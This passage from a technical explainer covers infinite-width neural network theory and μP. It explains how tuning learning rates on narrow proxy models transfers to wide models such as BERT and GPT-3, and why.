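In a simple example, φ(z) = z, the input and target are both 1, the learning rate is 0.5, and the loss is half the squared error. At the start u and v are unrelated, so the average of uv, and hence the output, is 0. The slope χ is 0 − 1 = −1, and the first step changes u to u + 0.5v and v to v + 0.5u. The output is now 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, which equals the target, so training stops. The round cloud of (u, v) pairs has become an ellipse, with a correlation of 0.8 between u and v. A network of finite width behaves almost the same way, but its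 cloud is a random sample, so its output typically misses the target by about 1/√n, or 0.06 at width 256 and 0.016 at width 4,096.

The exact calculation soon becomes impractical with more layers and curved activation functions. Yang and Hu note that even for polynomial activation functions, the degree of the expressions grows like 2ᵗ over t training steps, reaching roughly 1,024 after ten. They could check the theory only over a few steps, and there it agreed with the average of 100 networks of width 1,024 or 4,096.

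### The same limit from physics

Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022), in *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks*, derive the same limit using dynamical mean-field theory, a method from the physics of disordered magnets called spin glasses. They track how similar the hidden activations and the gradients are for every pair of inputs and every pair of training times. These similarities are again averages over neurons.

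The derivation first averages over all random initializations, which gives an integral over every possible set of similarities. Each set has a weight of the form exp(nS), where n is the width and S depends on the set but not on n. As n grows, the sets that make S stationary dominate the integral, much as the most likely fraction of heads dominates in a long run of coin flips, so the similarities settle at definite values.

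These similarities determine the distribution from which each neuron is independently drawn, and averaging over that distribution has to give back the same similarities. To find similarities that meet this condition, Bordelon and Pehlevan guess initial values, sample neurons, recompute the similarities, and repeat until the values stop changing. The computation takes polynomial rather than exponential time, so it can follow longer training runs. The physics derivation is less rigorous than the Tensor Programs proofs, but it yields the same equations. It also includes an adjustable strength of feature learning, which runs continuously from the kernel limit at zero to μP and beyond.

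### If training stops, it has fit the data

Neither theory by itself shows whether the limiting network fits its training data. In the kernel regime, researchers had proved that wide networks fit theirs, because the random features hardly change during training and are varied enough to fit any labels. Features that do change could in principle become too similar to fit the labels.

*Global Convergence and Rich Feature Learning in L-Layer Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves that under μP, the features of different training examples remain linearly independent at every step of gradient descent, meaning that no example's features are a weighted sum of the others'. When training converges, the update to the output layer is zero. That update is the sum of the examples' features, each multiplied by the error signal on that example. Because the features are linearly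 independent, the sum can be zero only if every error signal is zero, so the network has reached a global minimum, the lowest possible training loss.

The result assumes that training converges, but Chen and colleagues don't prove that it does, or how quickly. It covers perceptrons with smooth nonlinearities such as tanh and SiLU, but not ReLU, and requires a mild condition on the inputs that random data satisfy. Their experiments were small, using ten CIFAR-10 images and widths from 8 to 4,096. Among the four parameterizations they tested with SiLU, only μP produced features that changed substantially during training and stayed varied in the widest networks. The theorem also doesn't distinguish between functions that fit the training data equally well, as "get the coin" and "go right" did in CoinRun.

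### What stays fixed while width grows

All these theorems send width to infinity and hold nearly everything else still:

- **Training steps.** The number of steps, T, is the same at every width. Yang and Hu defended this with evidence from the time that, on a fixed compute budget, a larger model trained more briefly does better.
- **Data.** The dataset, the batch size and the size of each input don't grow. Each example in each step adds one direction to a hidden matrix, so at width 4,096 a batch of 256 adds as many directions as the matrix has after only 16 steps. The theory assumes that the width is far larger than this count. Lauditi, Pehlevan and Bordelon (2026), in *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks*, say that this regime describes wide image networks on simple tasks but is too optimistic about performance when there is a lot of data relative to the model's size.
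- **Outputs.** The number of outputs is fixed too. Lauditi and colleagues found that with many outputs, as in language modeling, training can reshape the whole of a weight matrix, whereas the theory has a few learned directions standing out from an unchanged random background.
- **Depth.** The number of layers is constant. *Tensor Programs VI* later let it grow.

The theorems also require a smooth nonlinearity, so plain ReLU doesn't strictly qualify, although close smooth approximations to it do. The optimizer must process gradients entry by entry. Adam does this, but Muon doesn't, because its update depends on the whole matrix at once.

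### Convergence on one input at a time

Under these assumptions, for any input and training step fixed in advance, the network's output converges with probability 1, as width grows, to a number that doesn't depend on the random initialization. Two wide enough networks therefore give nearly the same output on that input at that step, even if their seeds or widths differ. If the output is used to choose between two actions, the choice also stops changing once the network is wide enough, unless the limiting scores are tied.

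The Master Theorem gives no rate of convergence, so researchers can't use it to determine whether a width of 256 is enough. Agazzi, Mosig García and Trevisan (2026), in *Quantitative Gaussian-Process limits of Tensor Programs*, proved an error bound of order 1/√n for width n, so halving the bound requires four times the width. But their bound applies only to untrained networks and a restricted class of programs. Rates for trained networks exist in particular cases. For example, *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets* (2025) bounds the error of deep residual networks after a fixed number of training steps, using methods from outside the Tensor Programs series.

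The guarantee also isn't uniform over inputs. For example, a network of width n could differ from the limit only on inputs between 0 and 1/n. Any fixed input eventually falls outside that interval as n grows, so the outputs converge on every input, even though the network at each width still differs from the limit on some inputs. The guarantee therefore covers a fixed list of conflict tests in the limit, but not a new search for the worst input at each width.

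For any fixed number of training steps, a wide enough network stays close to the limit throughout. But the required width may grow with the number of steps, so a network of a given width may drift away from the limit if it trains long enough. Yang and Hu expected that a version of the theorem with explicit convergence rates would let training time grow with width. Until someone proves such a version for deep networks that learn features, the theorems don't rule out new behavior late in a long run or on rare inputs.

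## Do the best hyperparameters of a narrow model carry over to a wide one?

Developers usually need to know only whether the learning rate that works best on a narrow model also works well on a wide one. They can test this by experiment, without knowing how wide a network must be before its outputs settle, which the Tensor Programs theorems don't establish. *Tensor Programs V* reported the first such experiments under μP and introduced the name μTransfer for tuning hyperparameters on a narrow model and reusing them on a wide one.

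### Tuning a small model and copying the result

The developer parameterizes the large target model in μP, trains a much narrower proxy many times with different hyperparameters, and then trains the target once with the best ones. The base value of each hyperparameter carries over, and the μP rules convert it into an actual value for each layer.

*Tensor Programs V* illustrates the idea with a problem without a network. We add up n random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, multiply the sum by c, and choose c to minimize the average of some function of the result. The sum is typically about √n in size, so the best c shrinks as n grows, and a value tuned at n = 256 is four times too large at n = 4,096. If we write c = α/√n and tune α instead, the result follows nearly the same bell curve at every large n, and the best α barely changes.

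The same example shows why μP has to scale every hyperparameter at once. Suppose c is the sum of two settings, and only one is scaled correctly. The other stays at 0.1 and contributes 0.1√n to the total, which is 1.6 at n = 256 and 6.4 at n = 4,096. If the best total is 10, the best value of the correctly scaled setting still falls from 8.4 to 3.6. In a network, a badly scaled output layer can shift the best learning rate for the whole model in the same way.

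### The experiments on BERT and GPT-3

The team first compared two ways of tuning a translation model with 40 million parameters on a fixed budget, which let them try either 5 settings on the full model or 64 on a proxy a quarter as wide. Over 25 repetitions of the search, the median score on BLEU, a measure of translation quality, was 35.00 with direct tuning and 35.33 with the proxy. The proxy search was also more reliable, with a 25th-percentile score of 35.27 compared with 33.62 for direct tuning. When the team copied settings between the same two sizes under SP, training diverged.

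Tuning a narrow proxy model works better because it lets the developer try more settings. For the same number of settings, tuning the wide model directly gave slightly better results, although this difference seemed to vanish as the number grew.

A larger test used BERT, an early language model. The proxy had 13 million parameters and a width of 256. The team trained it with 256 random combinations of six hyperparameters, for 100,000 steps each. They then used the best combination to train both BERT-base (110 million parameters) and BERT-large (350 million) for a million steps. The search took about as much compute as training BERT-large once. BERT-large reached a test loss of 1.683, against 1.731 with the hyperparameters of a well-tuned public version. The experiment went beyond the theory, which covers only width, because the proxy was also shallower than its targets and trained for a tenth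 as long.

The largest target was a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters, 32 blocks and a width of 4,096. Reducing the width to 256 gave a proxy of about 40 million parameters, 168 times smaller. The team trained it 350 times on 4 billion tokens (pieces of words) and 117 times on 16 billion, and 101 of these 467 runs diverged or otherwise failed to finish. The target itself trained on 300 billion tokens. Compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so the search cost this fraction of the target's training:

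(40 million × (350 × 4 billion + 117 × 16 billion)) / (6.7 billion × 300 billion) ≈ 0.07

The learning rate and the scale of the initial weights had the largest effect, and most other settings made almost no difference. The resulting model reached a validation loss of 1.98, against 2.03 for a rerun with GPT-3's original hyperparameters, and on most tasks it did about as well as the original 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 model.

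The improvement in this comparison can't be attributed to the hyperparameters alone, because the rerun mistakenly used an older way of encoding word positions, and it trained with 16-bit numbers while the new model used 32-bit ones. Nobody tuned the 6.7-billion-parameter model directly, because that would have taken far too much compute, so the experiment can't show how close the copied learning rate was to the best one. It does show that a search using 7% of the final run's compute can find hyperparameters that train a large model well.

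Copying hyperparameters under SP doesn't always hurt accuracy much. On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, the team tuned an image network at an eighth of its full width. With the copied hyperparameters, the full network classified 76.75% of the images correctly under SP and 77.16% under μP.

### Which hyperparameters transfer

*Tensor Programs V* classes the hyperparameters for optimization as transferable across width. These are the learning rate and its schedule, momentum, Adam's averaging constants, the scale of each layer's initial weights, and the fixed multipliers. Weight decay, dropout (which switches off random units during training), and other hyperparameters that mainly prevent overfitting don't transfer reliably. Their best values depend on the amount of data as well as the size of the model, and μP doesn't account for the data. For the same reason, the team chose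 BERT's fine-tuning settings by hand.

The team also found that the best hyperparameters roughly carried over when depth, batch size, sequence length or training time changed. Its evidence for this was only experimental, and there were exceptions, such as the best scale for the initial weights, which changed with depth.

A proxy can also be too small. The paper's rough minimum for language models is a width of 256, a depth of 4, a batch size of 32, texts of 128 tokens and 5,000 training steps. Very small attention heads make search results noisy, so the team recommends keeping the key and query lists at about 32 numbers even when everything else shrinks. Activation functions that flatten out, such as tanh, distort the search systematically. Activations fluctuate more in narrow networks than in wide ones, so more of them land on the flat parts of the curve, where gradients are small.

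Hyperparameters can also transfer from a wide model to a narrow one. Some hyperparameter combinations made a transformer of width 8,192 diverge halfway through training. The team copied one of these to a model of width 256, which also diverged, and studied the failure there. In this case, the similarity between the two models extended beyond the best learning rate to a particular training failure.

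### Later measurements

*Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) cites two later studies, by Lingle and by Vlassis and colleagues, that also observed transfer across width under μP. Hayou's *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2026) lists other studies that found mixed results in language models and image generators.

In *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures*, Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained each target model with the proxy's best learning rate and with its own, and called the relative difference in loss the transfer gap. Their models combined transformer blocks with state-space blocks, which read text by updating a fixed-size memory. Under μP, the gap was close to zero at widths from 256 to 2,048. In pure transformers, which they also tested, the best learning rate under SP fell from 0.003 at width 256 to 0.0003 at width 1,024,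 while under μP it was 1.0 at both widths.

In the main sweeps, each learning rate was about three times the one before, so a gap of zero does not rule out a smaller shift in the optimum. This hardly matters for a developer, because any rate between about 0.5 and 1.5 worked well in a finer search.

The hybrid models also failed the coordinate check, the usual test of a μP implementation, and state-space blocks fall outside the Tensor Programs theorems, but the learning rate still transferred. Seo and colleagues attribute this to Adam, which rescales each weight's gradient separately and so evens out the differences between the two kinds of block. The learning rate can therefore transfer even when a model fails the check.

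### A proof for linear networks

Until recently, the case for transfer was an informal argument. Networks under μP approach a limit, so their best learning rate should approach one too. Hayou proved this for deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear functions between their layers:

f(x) = Vᵀ W_L … W₂ W₁ W₀ x

The proof covers gradient descent on the whole dataset with squared error. Training updates only the L hidden matrices, W₁ to W_L, and leaves W₀ and V at their random starting values. In such a network, the output after any number of steps is a polynomial in the learning rate η, so finding the best learning rate means minimizing a polynomial.

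After one step under μP, the coefficient of ηᵏ shrinks as n^(−(k−1)/2) for every k above 1, and only the term in η survives in a very wide network. For one training example with inputs of typical size 1 and target y, the output approaches

f(x) = ηLy

Each hidden matrix contributes ηy, so the output reaches the target when η = 1/L. With three hidden matrices, the best learning rate for this step is close to 1/3 in any wide enough network. Under SP, the entries of V are √n times as large. The change in the output depends on their squares, so one step moves the output about n times as far, and the best learning rate falls toward zero as the network widens.

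Later steps are much harder to analyze. With three hidden matrices, the polynomial has degree 3 after one step and up to 24 after two, and no simple formula gives its lowest point. Hayou instead uses the Master Theorem of Tensor Programs, which implies that every coefficient converges to a fixed number as the width grows. The limiting loss is decreasing at η = 0 and rises without bound as η grows, so its minimum lies at a positive, finite learning rate. If only one learning rate attains that minimum, the best learning rate at width n converges to it.

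Hayou also proved that the distance from the limit is at most of order 1/√n after the first step, but there is no such bound for later steps. The learning rate also transferred in experiments that the theorem doesn't cover, on ReLU networks with 3, 9 and 27 layers trained with Adam. Kalra and Barkeshli note that there is still no proof for networks in general. *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) studies the case where training time grows with width.

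Convergence to a nonzero limit is necessary for transfer, but it doesn't guarantee that a small proxy is useful. If the best learning rate's distance from its limit shrank as 1/log n at width n, for example, going from width 256 to width 65,536 would only halve that distance. The best learning rate for a practical proxy could then be far from the best one for its target. Even when the distance is small, its effect on the loss must be small compared with what the developer gains from the extra width.

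### When transfer is fast

Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, turn this comparison into a definition. Let Rₙ(η) be the final loss of a model of width n with base learning rate η, and let ηₙ be the best rate at that width. R∞ and η∞ are the same quantities for an infinitely wide model. They then compare:

- **Loss gap:** |Rₙ(ηₙ) − R∞(η∞)|, how much worse a well-tuned model of width n is than a well-tuned infinitely wide one.
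- **Hyperparameter gap:** |ηₙ − η∞|, how far the proxy's best rate is from the best rate at infinite width.
- **Transfer cost:** R∞(ηₙ) − R∞(η∞), how much loss the infinitely wide model suffers from using the proxy's best rate.

Near its lowest point, a smooth loss curve looks like a parabola, so the extra loss from using a transferred hyperparameter grows as the square of its distance from the wide model's optimum. Halving a learning rate's distance from the optimum cuts the extra loss to a quarter. This is the main reason that small errors in transferred hyperparameters do little harm.

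The parabola also limits how poorly hyperparameters can transfer. If two loss curves differ by no more than ε at any learning rate, and one has curvature τ at its lowest point, their best learning rates are at most 2√(ε/τ) apart. The hyperparameter gap therefore shrinks at least as fast as the square root of the loss gap, and the extra loss from transfer shrinks at least as fast as the loss gap itself. Ghosh and colleagues call transfer fast when this extra loss shrinks strictly faster than the loss gap.

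If the loss gap shrinks with width n as n^−α and the hyperparameter gap as n^−β, the extra loss from transfer shrinks as n^−2β, and transfer is fast when β is greater than α/2. For example, if α is 1/2, widening the proxy from 256 to 4,096 cuts the loss gap by a factor of 4. If β is also 1/2, the extra loss from transfer falls by a factor of 16, so it soon becomes negligible beside the loss gap. If β is 1/4, it falls by only a factor of 4 and remains the same share of the loss gap.

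This argument assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and is noticeably curved around it. It also explains why the optimum drifts under a poor parameterization. If another scaling rule reaches a lower loss in very wide networks, a developer who tunes a wide network under the poor rule will pick values that approximate the better rule. Because the two rules scale differently, those values have to keep changing with width. Ghosh and colleagues prove that any two rules that allow transfer must reach the same best loss at infinite width.

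### Why fast transfer saves compute

Suppose that a training run at width n costs n² operations. Tuning h hyperparameters on a grid with spacing ρ takes about ρ^−h runs. The best point on the grid misses the true optimum by about ρ, which adds about ρ² to the loss. A developer with a total budget F who tunes the final model directly runs the whole search at one width:

F ≈ n²ρ^−h, excess loss ≈ ρ² + n^−α

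The excess loss is the distance from the best loss of an infinitely wide model. With transfer, the developer searches at a small width n and then trains one model of a larger width, M:

F ≈ n²ρ^−h + M², excess loss ≈ ρ² + n^−2β + M^−α

Direct tuning requires training the full-width model at every point on the grid. Transfer requires training it only once, but adds the term n^−2β, the transfer cost. Whether transfer is worthwhile depends on how quickly that term shrinks.

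Suppose α = 1/2 and there are six hyperparameters, as in the BERT search. With the best choice of widths and grid, direct tuning needs 128 times the compute to halve the excess loss. Transfer needs only 32 times if β = 1/2, but it needs 128 times, the same as direct tuning, if β = 1/4, which is exactly α/2. Ghosh and colleagues prove more generally that, for large budgets, transfer beats direct tuning exactly when β is greater than α/2. Under their assumptions, transfer never does worse.

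### Cases of fast and slow transfer

Transfer is provably fast in random-features regression. The model has one hidden layer of random weights that never change, and training fits only the output weights. The hyperparameter is the ridge penalty, which discourages large output weights. If d is the number of inputs and n is the width, the loss gap shrinks as d/n and the hyperparameter gap shrinks at least that fast, so α is 1 and β is at least 1. Doubling the width halves the loss gap and cuts the bound on the extra loss from transfer to a quarter. This is weak evidence about μP, since the model learns no features. The ridge penalty is also among the settings that *Tensor Programs V* found unreliable. It transfers here because the theorem keeps the amount of data per input fixed while the width grows.

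Nobody can measure these exponents precisely in language models, because that would require training an infinitely wide one, but the available evidence points to fast transfer. Ghosh and colleagues trained four-layer transformers on Wikipedia text with Adam under μP, at widths from 128 to 2,048. The best learning rate at width 128 was essentially optimal at every larger width. The part of the loss that extra width can remove fell more slowly, as n^−0.52 for width n, so halving it took about four times the width. They suggest that a few dominant directions in the weight updates set the best learning rate, and that these directions look nearly the same at every width.

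μP doesn't guarantee this. In another experiment, a network with one hidden layer had to decide whether a random point in 64 dimensions lay outside a sphere, with the radius set so that half of the points did. The network used ReLU, Adam and the μP rules, with widths up to 16,384. The best learning rate appeared to approach a limit but was still drifting upward, and the fitted exponents put β at about α/2, so transfer had no clear advantage over direct tuning. Ghosh and colleagues suspect that the task itself is responsible. Approximating this function well with one hidden layer takes a number of units that grows exponentially with the dimension, so networks of practical width may be a poor guide to the infinite-width limit.

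The most troubling case for anyone who relies on small models is a multi-index task, in which the target depends on only a few directions in the input. The network had to predict a quantity computed from 15 of its 64 inputs. As the width grew, the best learning rate moved steadily toward 0.1 and seemed to be converging. At width 8,192 it jumped abruptly, and the old optimum was clearly wrong for wider networks. A developer who had tested widths up to 4,096 would have had good reason to expect the learning rate to transfer.

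The loss curves in this task have two valleys, which breaks the framework's assumption of a single lowest point. Ghosh and colleagues offer a possible explanation. Training the first layer can change the direction and strength of each unit, while training the second layer can change only the strength. These two ways of lowering the loss have different best learning rates, and which one dominates may depend on width. When they divided the second layer's learning rate by 50, the curves had roughly one valley, the optimum was more stable across widths, and the loss was lower. The original optimum had looked stable only because the switch from one way dominating to the other happens at widths too large to test with little compute.

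## What makes the learning rate carry over in practice?

Learning rates often transfer between language models that break μP's assumptions. The theory holds the number of training steps, the batch size, and the vocabulary size fixed as width grows, but real training runs often have more steps than a layer has units, batches of around a million tokens, and vocabularies much larger than the width. Four research groups have proposed explanations for why the learning rate still transfers. They studied different parts of training, and most of their findings are compatible.

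### A few directions that barely depend on width

Ghosh and colleagues proposed that a few dominant directions determine the best learning rate. To test this, they split the loss reduction at each training step into parts. For a small step, the change in loss is close to the sum of each weight's gradient times its change. This approximation requires the weights to follow a smooth path, but in real training they oscillate, so the researchers applied it to a running average of the weights. There it matched the true loss almost exactly.

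For a weight matrix with gradient G and update ΔW, they computed

S = ½(GᵀΔW + ΔWᵀG)

The eigenvalues of S add up to that matrix's contribution to the change in loss, and each eigenvalue belongs to one direction in the layer's input. The k largest eigenvalues add up to the dominant part of this contribution, and the others add up to the remainder. Summing each part over all layers and steps splits the loss reduction of a whole training run into a dominant part and a remainder.

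In four-layer Llama-style transformers trained with Adam under μP, the dominant part with k = 60 was nearly the same at every width throughout training and accounted for most of the loss reduction. Wider models did better because of the remainder, especially late in training.

The dominant part can explain transfer only if it also determines the best learning rate. Ghosh and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis at many learning rates, choosing k separately for each width. When they plotted the dominant part against the learning rate, the curves for narrow models nearly overlapped the curve for width 2,048, and their lowest points were close to those of the full loss. The remainder was flatter near those points, so adding it hardly moved them. The overlap is partly a product of the method, because the procedure for choosing k tends to select values at which the curves match and the remainder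 is flat. But the run with k fixed at 60 showed the same stability across widths.

The results were weaker with Muon, the optimizer whose updates stretch every direction equally. The dominant part matched across widths only up to a k of about 10. The best learning rate shifted more than with Adam, and the rate tuned at width 128 was clearly too far from the best rate for the widest models. Muon still reached a lower loss than Adam overall. Dion, a related optimizer that equalizes only a chosen number of directions, gave much better transfer when this number was capped at 128 than when it grew to half the width.

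Other experiments with Muon were more successful. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reports good transfer when the learning rate scales as √(fan-out/fan-in) and poor transfer under several other rules. *Extending μP* (2026) also reports transfer with Muon, on Llama 2. When Ghosh and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with Muon, the best rate again moved with width, but the loss curve was so flat that the shift had almost no effect on the loss. Concentrating the loss reduction in a few directions may therefore help transfer without being necessary for it.

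Having a few directions account for most of the loss change is also not sufficient for fast transfer. In the linear network of *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons*, only one matrix learns, and a single direction accounts for the whole approximate loss change at every step. Yet transfer is fast only for some training data, where fast means that the extra loss from using a transferred learning rate shrinks faster than the loss gap between narrow and wide models. Transfer isn't fast when the data vary equally in every direction. An infinitely wide network can fit such data perfectly in one step, so a narrow network has no larger source of error that would make the effect of a slightly wrong learning rate negligible by comparison.

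In the same linear model, the sharpest curvature of the loss sets only the learning rate at which training becomes unstable, while the best rate for a long run also depends on the gentlest curvature. In one example with four training inputs, the strengths of the data's directions range from 1 to 7. Training becomes unstable at a rate of 8/7, or about 1.14, while the best rate approaches 8/(7 + 1) = 1. This casts doubt on a simpler explanation, that the learning rate transfers because the sharpest curvature sets the best rate and stays the same across widths. Ghosh and colleagues cite Noci and colleagues, who found that the sharpest curvatures do quickly become independent of width under μP.

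Ghosh and colleagues also asked which training examples depend on the remainder. They trained perceptrons on CIFAR-10 images and ranked the directions at each step from most to least dominant. For each image, they then computed the average rank of the directions that changed its loss, called the mean component index. An index of 1 means only the top direction changed the image's loss. At width 128, the average index was about 13. The images with the lowest values were simple pictures of airplanes, while those with the highest were complex pictures from several classes, and the network learned these complex pictures poorly.

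On the easiest quarter of the images, the best learning rate was almost the same at every width. On the hardest 5%, the best rate fell as the network widened, and the rate tuned on a narrow network did noticeably worse. The set of easy images also varied less across widths and random seeds than the set of hard ones. A learning rate can therefore transfer well when measured by average test loss but poorly on a test of unusual or difficult cases.

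### Weight decay after the early steps

Ghosh and colleagues divide the loss into parts that do and don't depend on width. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer*, instead divide training into an early and a late phase. They measured how much a single update changes a layer's output Y, relative to the size of that output:

‖ΔY‖/‖Y‖ = (a_update/a_weights) × ‖ΔW‖/‖W‖

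Here a_update and a_weights measure how closely the update and the weights align with the input, on a scale from 0 to 1. μP assumes that a_update doesn't depend on the width n and that a_weights falls as 1/√n, as it does for random weights. The ratio a_update/a_weights then grows as √n, so the relative size of each update must shrink as 1/√n to compensate.

In Llama-style models, the ratio started out larger in wider networks, as μP assumes, but soon fell to about 1 at every width. From then on, wide and narrow networks needed relative updates of the same size, so μP's updates were too small for the wide ones.

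Kosson and colleagues trace the fall in alignment to large batches. Each update averages contributions from B tokens. A token's own contribution aligns fully with its activations, while each other token's contribution overlaps with them only by chance and has about 1/√n of the effect, where n is the width. If these chance effects have random signs, together they are about √(B/n) times as large as the effect of the token's own contribution, or about 23 times for a batch of 1,048,576 tokens and a width of 2,048. Early in training, the gradients from different tokens point in similar directions, so the update stays well aligned despite the large batch. As training continues, the gradients become less similar and the chance overlaps dominate.

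Weight decay corrects the relative size of the updates. The common version of AdamW multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ at every step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay setting. The weights settle at a size where this shrinking balances the growth from new updates. After that, the size of each update relative to the weights is proportional to √(ηλ). When the width grows by a factor of 16, μP divides η by 16. If λ stays the same, the relative updates end up 4 times smaller. Independent weight decay multiplies λ by 16, which leaves ηλ and the relative updates unchanged.

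The team compared the two versions in Llama-style models with up to a billion parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens. The learning rate transferred well with independent weight decay and poorly with the standard version. Transfer was in between with no weight decay, where the weights keep growing until most of their size comes from past updates. The weights and the updates are then both proportional to the learning rate, so it cancels out of their ratio, and the relative updates again become similar across widths.

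If weight decay overrides μP's smaller updates later in training, μP mostly serves to keep updates small at the start. Developers already do this with warmup, which starts the learning rate low and raises it early in training. To see whether warmup could replace μP, Kosson and colleagues trained models without μP's scaling. Lengthening the usual linear warmup from 10% to 50% of training didn't give good transfer. Adding a second warmup that rose exponentially from 1/16 of the normal rate did give good transfer, although it needed tuning and μP remained slightly more stable at high learning rates. Image networks trained on ImageNet didn't need the extra warmup.

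These experiments used a simplified μP that scales the learning rates but leaves out the special output initialization and attention scale, so they test μP's learning-rate rule for hidden and output layers, not the whole parameterization. *Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also concludes that μP matches updates across widths only early in training, after which the optimizer and weight decay control them. But it recommends multiplying λ by √n rather than n. By the formula above, a 16-fold increase in width would then halve the relative updates.

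### The learning rate of the embedding layer

Kalra and Barkeshli looked for the cause in μP's individual rules. They first needed a way to measure how well the learning rate transfers, because a constant best learning rate is weak evidence of good transfer. For example, a developer who finds that the best rate falls as n^−0.7 can build that factor into the parameterization, and the remaining base rate will then be constant by construction.

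They fit one formula to the final losses at all widths and learning rates:

L(ν, n) = L∞ + A n^−α + ½ C n^γ (ν − ν∞ − B n^−β)²

Here ν is the base-2 logarithm of the learning rate, and ν∞ is its best value at infinite width. The first two terms give the best loss at width n, which approaches L∞ at a speed set by α. The last term is the cost of missing the best learning rate. The exponent β is the speed at which that rate settles, and γ describes how the curvature around it changes with width. Kalra and Barkeshli use the fit to define three metrics:

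- **Predictability error** is the average squared difference between the measured losses and the formula. A large value means that results from small models are a poor basis for extrapolation.
- **The robustness exponent**, κ = α − 2β + γ, compares the cost of a wrong learning rate with the loss that extra width can still remove. Their ratio scales as n^κ, so a negative κ means that errors matter less as models widen. If α and β are both 1/2 and γ is 0, κ is −1/2, and a 16-fold increase in width cuts the ratio by a factor of 4.
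- **Asymptotic loss degradation** is the gap between a parameterization's L∞ and the lowest L∞ among those tested. It catches parameterizations that transfer well but train worse models.

The second metric is hard to measure when transfer is good. If the best learning rate barely changes, a β near zero and a very large β fit the data equally well. Kalra and Barkeshli choose the large value, which makes κ strongly negative, so the sign of κ is more informative than its exact size.

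They trained GPT-style models on web text for 10,000 steps with AdamW, at widths from 128 to 2,048. Their version of SP, with its single learning rate divided by n, differs from μP in four settings, and they tested all 16 combinations. SP and μP had similar robustness and limiting losses, but SP's predictability error was about three times larger because its training was unstable near the best learning rate. The table gives the effect of changing one setting at a time.

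| Setting | Changing SP's rule to μP's | Changing μP's rule to SP's |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding learning rate | Matches μP on all three metrics | Training becomes unstable, as in SP |
| Attention scale | Transfer becomes fragile | Transfer becomes fragile |
| LayerNorm learning rate | Training becomes less stable | Almost no effect |
| Output initial variance | Almost no effect | Some instability at small widths |

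The embedding learning rate therefore accounts for most of μP's advantage. The attention result is harder to interpret because every attention head had 64 dimensions. Switching from 1/√d to 1/d therefore divided the scores by 8 at all widths and didn't test how the rule scales. The study also used one random seed for each configuration.

Kalra and Barkeshli then changed the embedding layer's learning rate partway through training. Lowering it early in a μP run slowed learning sharply and left a loss gap of 0.1 to 0.2 at the end. Raising it early in an SP run removed the instability and lowered the loss. Surprisingly, a layer that learns too slowly can make training unstable, and they don't fully explain why. Freezing the embeddings at their random starting values hurt both parameterizations, so later layers evidently can't make up for poor embeddings.

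This may be compatible with the results on weight decay, even though Kalra and Barkeshli found that some parameterizations transferred reliably without weight decay, and that more of it made the loss more predictable but worse. Each team held constant what the other varied. In their ablations, Kalra and Barkeshli scaled weight decay so that ηλ stayed the same across widths, which is the independent version. Kosson and colleagues never reduced the embedding rate with width, because μP's scaling applies only to the hidden and output layers. Good transfer may well require both a fast enough embedding rate and relative updates that stay the same size late in training.

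The right embedding rate may still depend on the vocabulary. Hayou and Liu (2025), in *Optimal Embedding Learning Rate in LLMs*, analyzed a small linear model with only an embedding and an output layer, and let the vocabulary grow with the width n. In this model, the ratio of the best embedding rate to the best hidden rate grows roughly as √n, while μP has it grow as n. They also found that, with a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens, the best embedding rate fell as transformers widened from 256 to 4,096. Their analysis gives a theoretical reason for the 1/√n embedding rule, which Blake and colleagues adopted in u-μP without one. It's also compatible with the ablations, which compared only a constant embedding rate with one that falls as 1/n. Those ablations show that the 1/n rate is too slow, but they don't show that a constant rate is best.

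### Large learning rates under standard parameterization

Under SP, the best learning rate falls more slowly than 1/n as the width n grows. Haas and colleagues attribute this to cross-entropy loss, which keeps training stable while the logits grow, after ruling out two other explanations.

One possible explanation was that updates lose their alignment in wide networks, which would make larger learning rates safe. In transformers trained for about 2,000 batches, alignment decreased over time but hardly depended on width. The other was a catapult effect, in which a learning rate that is too large first raises the loss and then moves the network to a flatter region where training is stable. In a two-layer linear network trained with squared error, the largest stable rate under SP still fell as 1/n despite this effect.

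The alignment result seems to contradict that of Kosson and colleagues. They suggest that the results differ because they measured single updates, while Haas and colleagues measured the total change since the start of training. The two groups also used different matrix norms, which affects the result. Haas and colleagues divided by the spectral norm, and Kosson and colleagues by the Frobenius norm. A random n × n matrix with entries of size σ stretches an unrelated vector by about σ√n, which is half the matrix's spectral norm at any width but only 1/√n of its Frobenius norm. In a hidden layer, Haas and colleagues' measure can therefore stay constant as width grows while Kosson and colleagues' measure falls.

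For perceptrons trained by gradient descent with cross-entropy, Haas and colleagues proved how each part of an SP network behaves when the learning rate scales as n^−a, with a between 1/2 and 1:

logits: n^(1−a),  hidden activation changes: n^(1/2−a),  input-layer activation changes: n^(−1/2−a)

At a = 1/2, the largest stable choice, the hidden layers learn at the same rate at every width, but the other layers don't. Going from width 256 to 4,096 makes the logits 4 times larger and the changes in the input layer's activations 16 times smaller. In image perceptrons and in GPT-style models trained by gradient descent, the best learning rates closely followed this 1/√n rule. With Adam, the best rate fell roughly as 1/√n when LayerNorm's scaling factors were trainable, and closer to 1/n when they weren't.

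This theory also helps explain the ablations. It predicts that under Adam with a 1/n rate, SP's hidden layers learn properly at any width and only two things go wrong: the input layer learns too slowly, and the large initial output weights make the logits grow. Raising the embedding rate fixes the first problem. Cross-entropy makes the second fairly harmless, which may be why the output variance mattered so little. Kalra and Barkeshli also credit learning-rate warmup.

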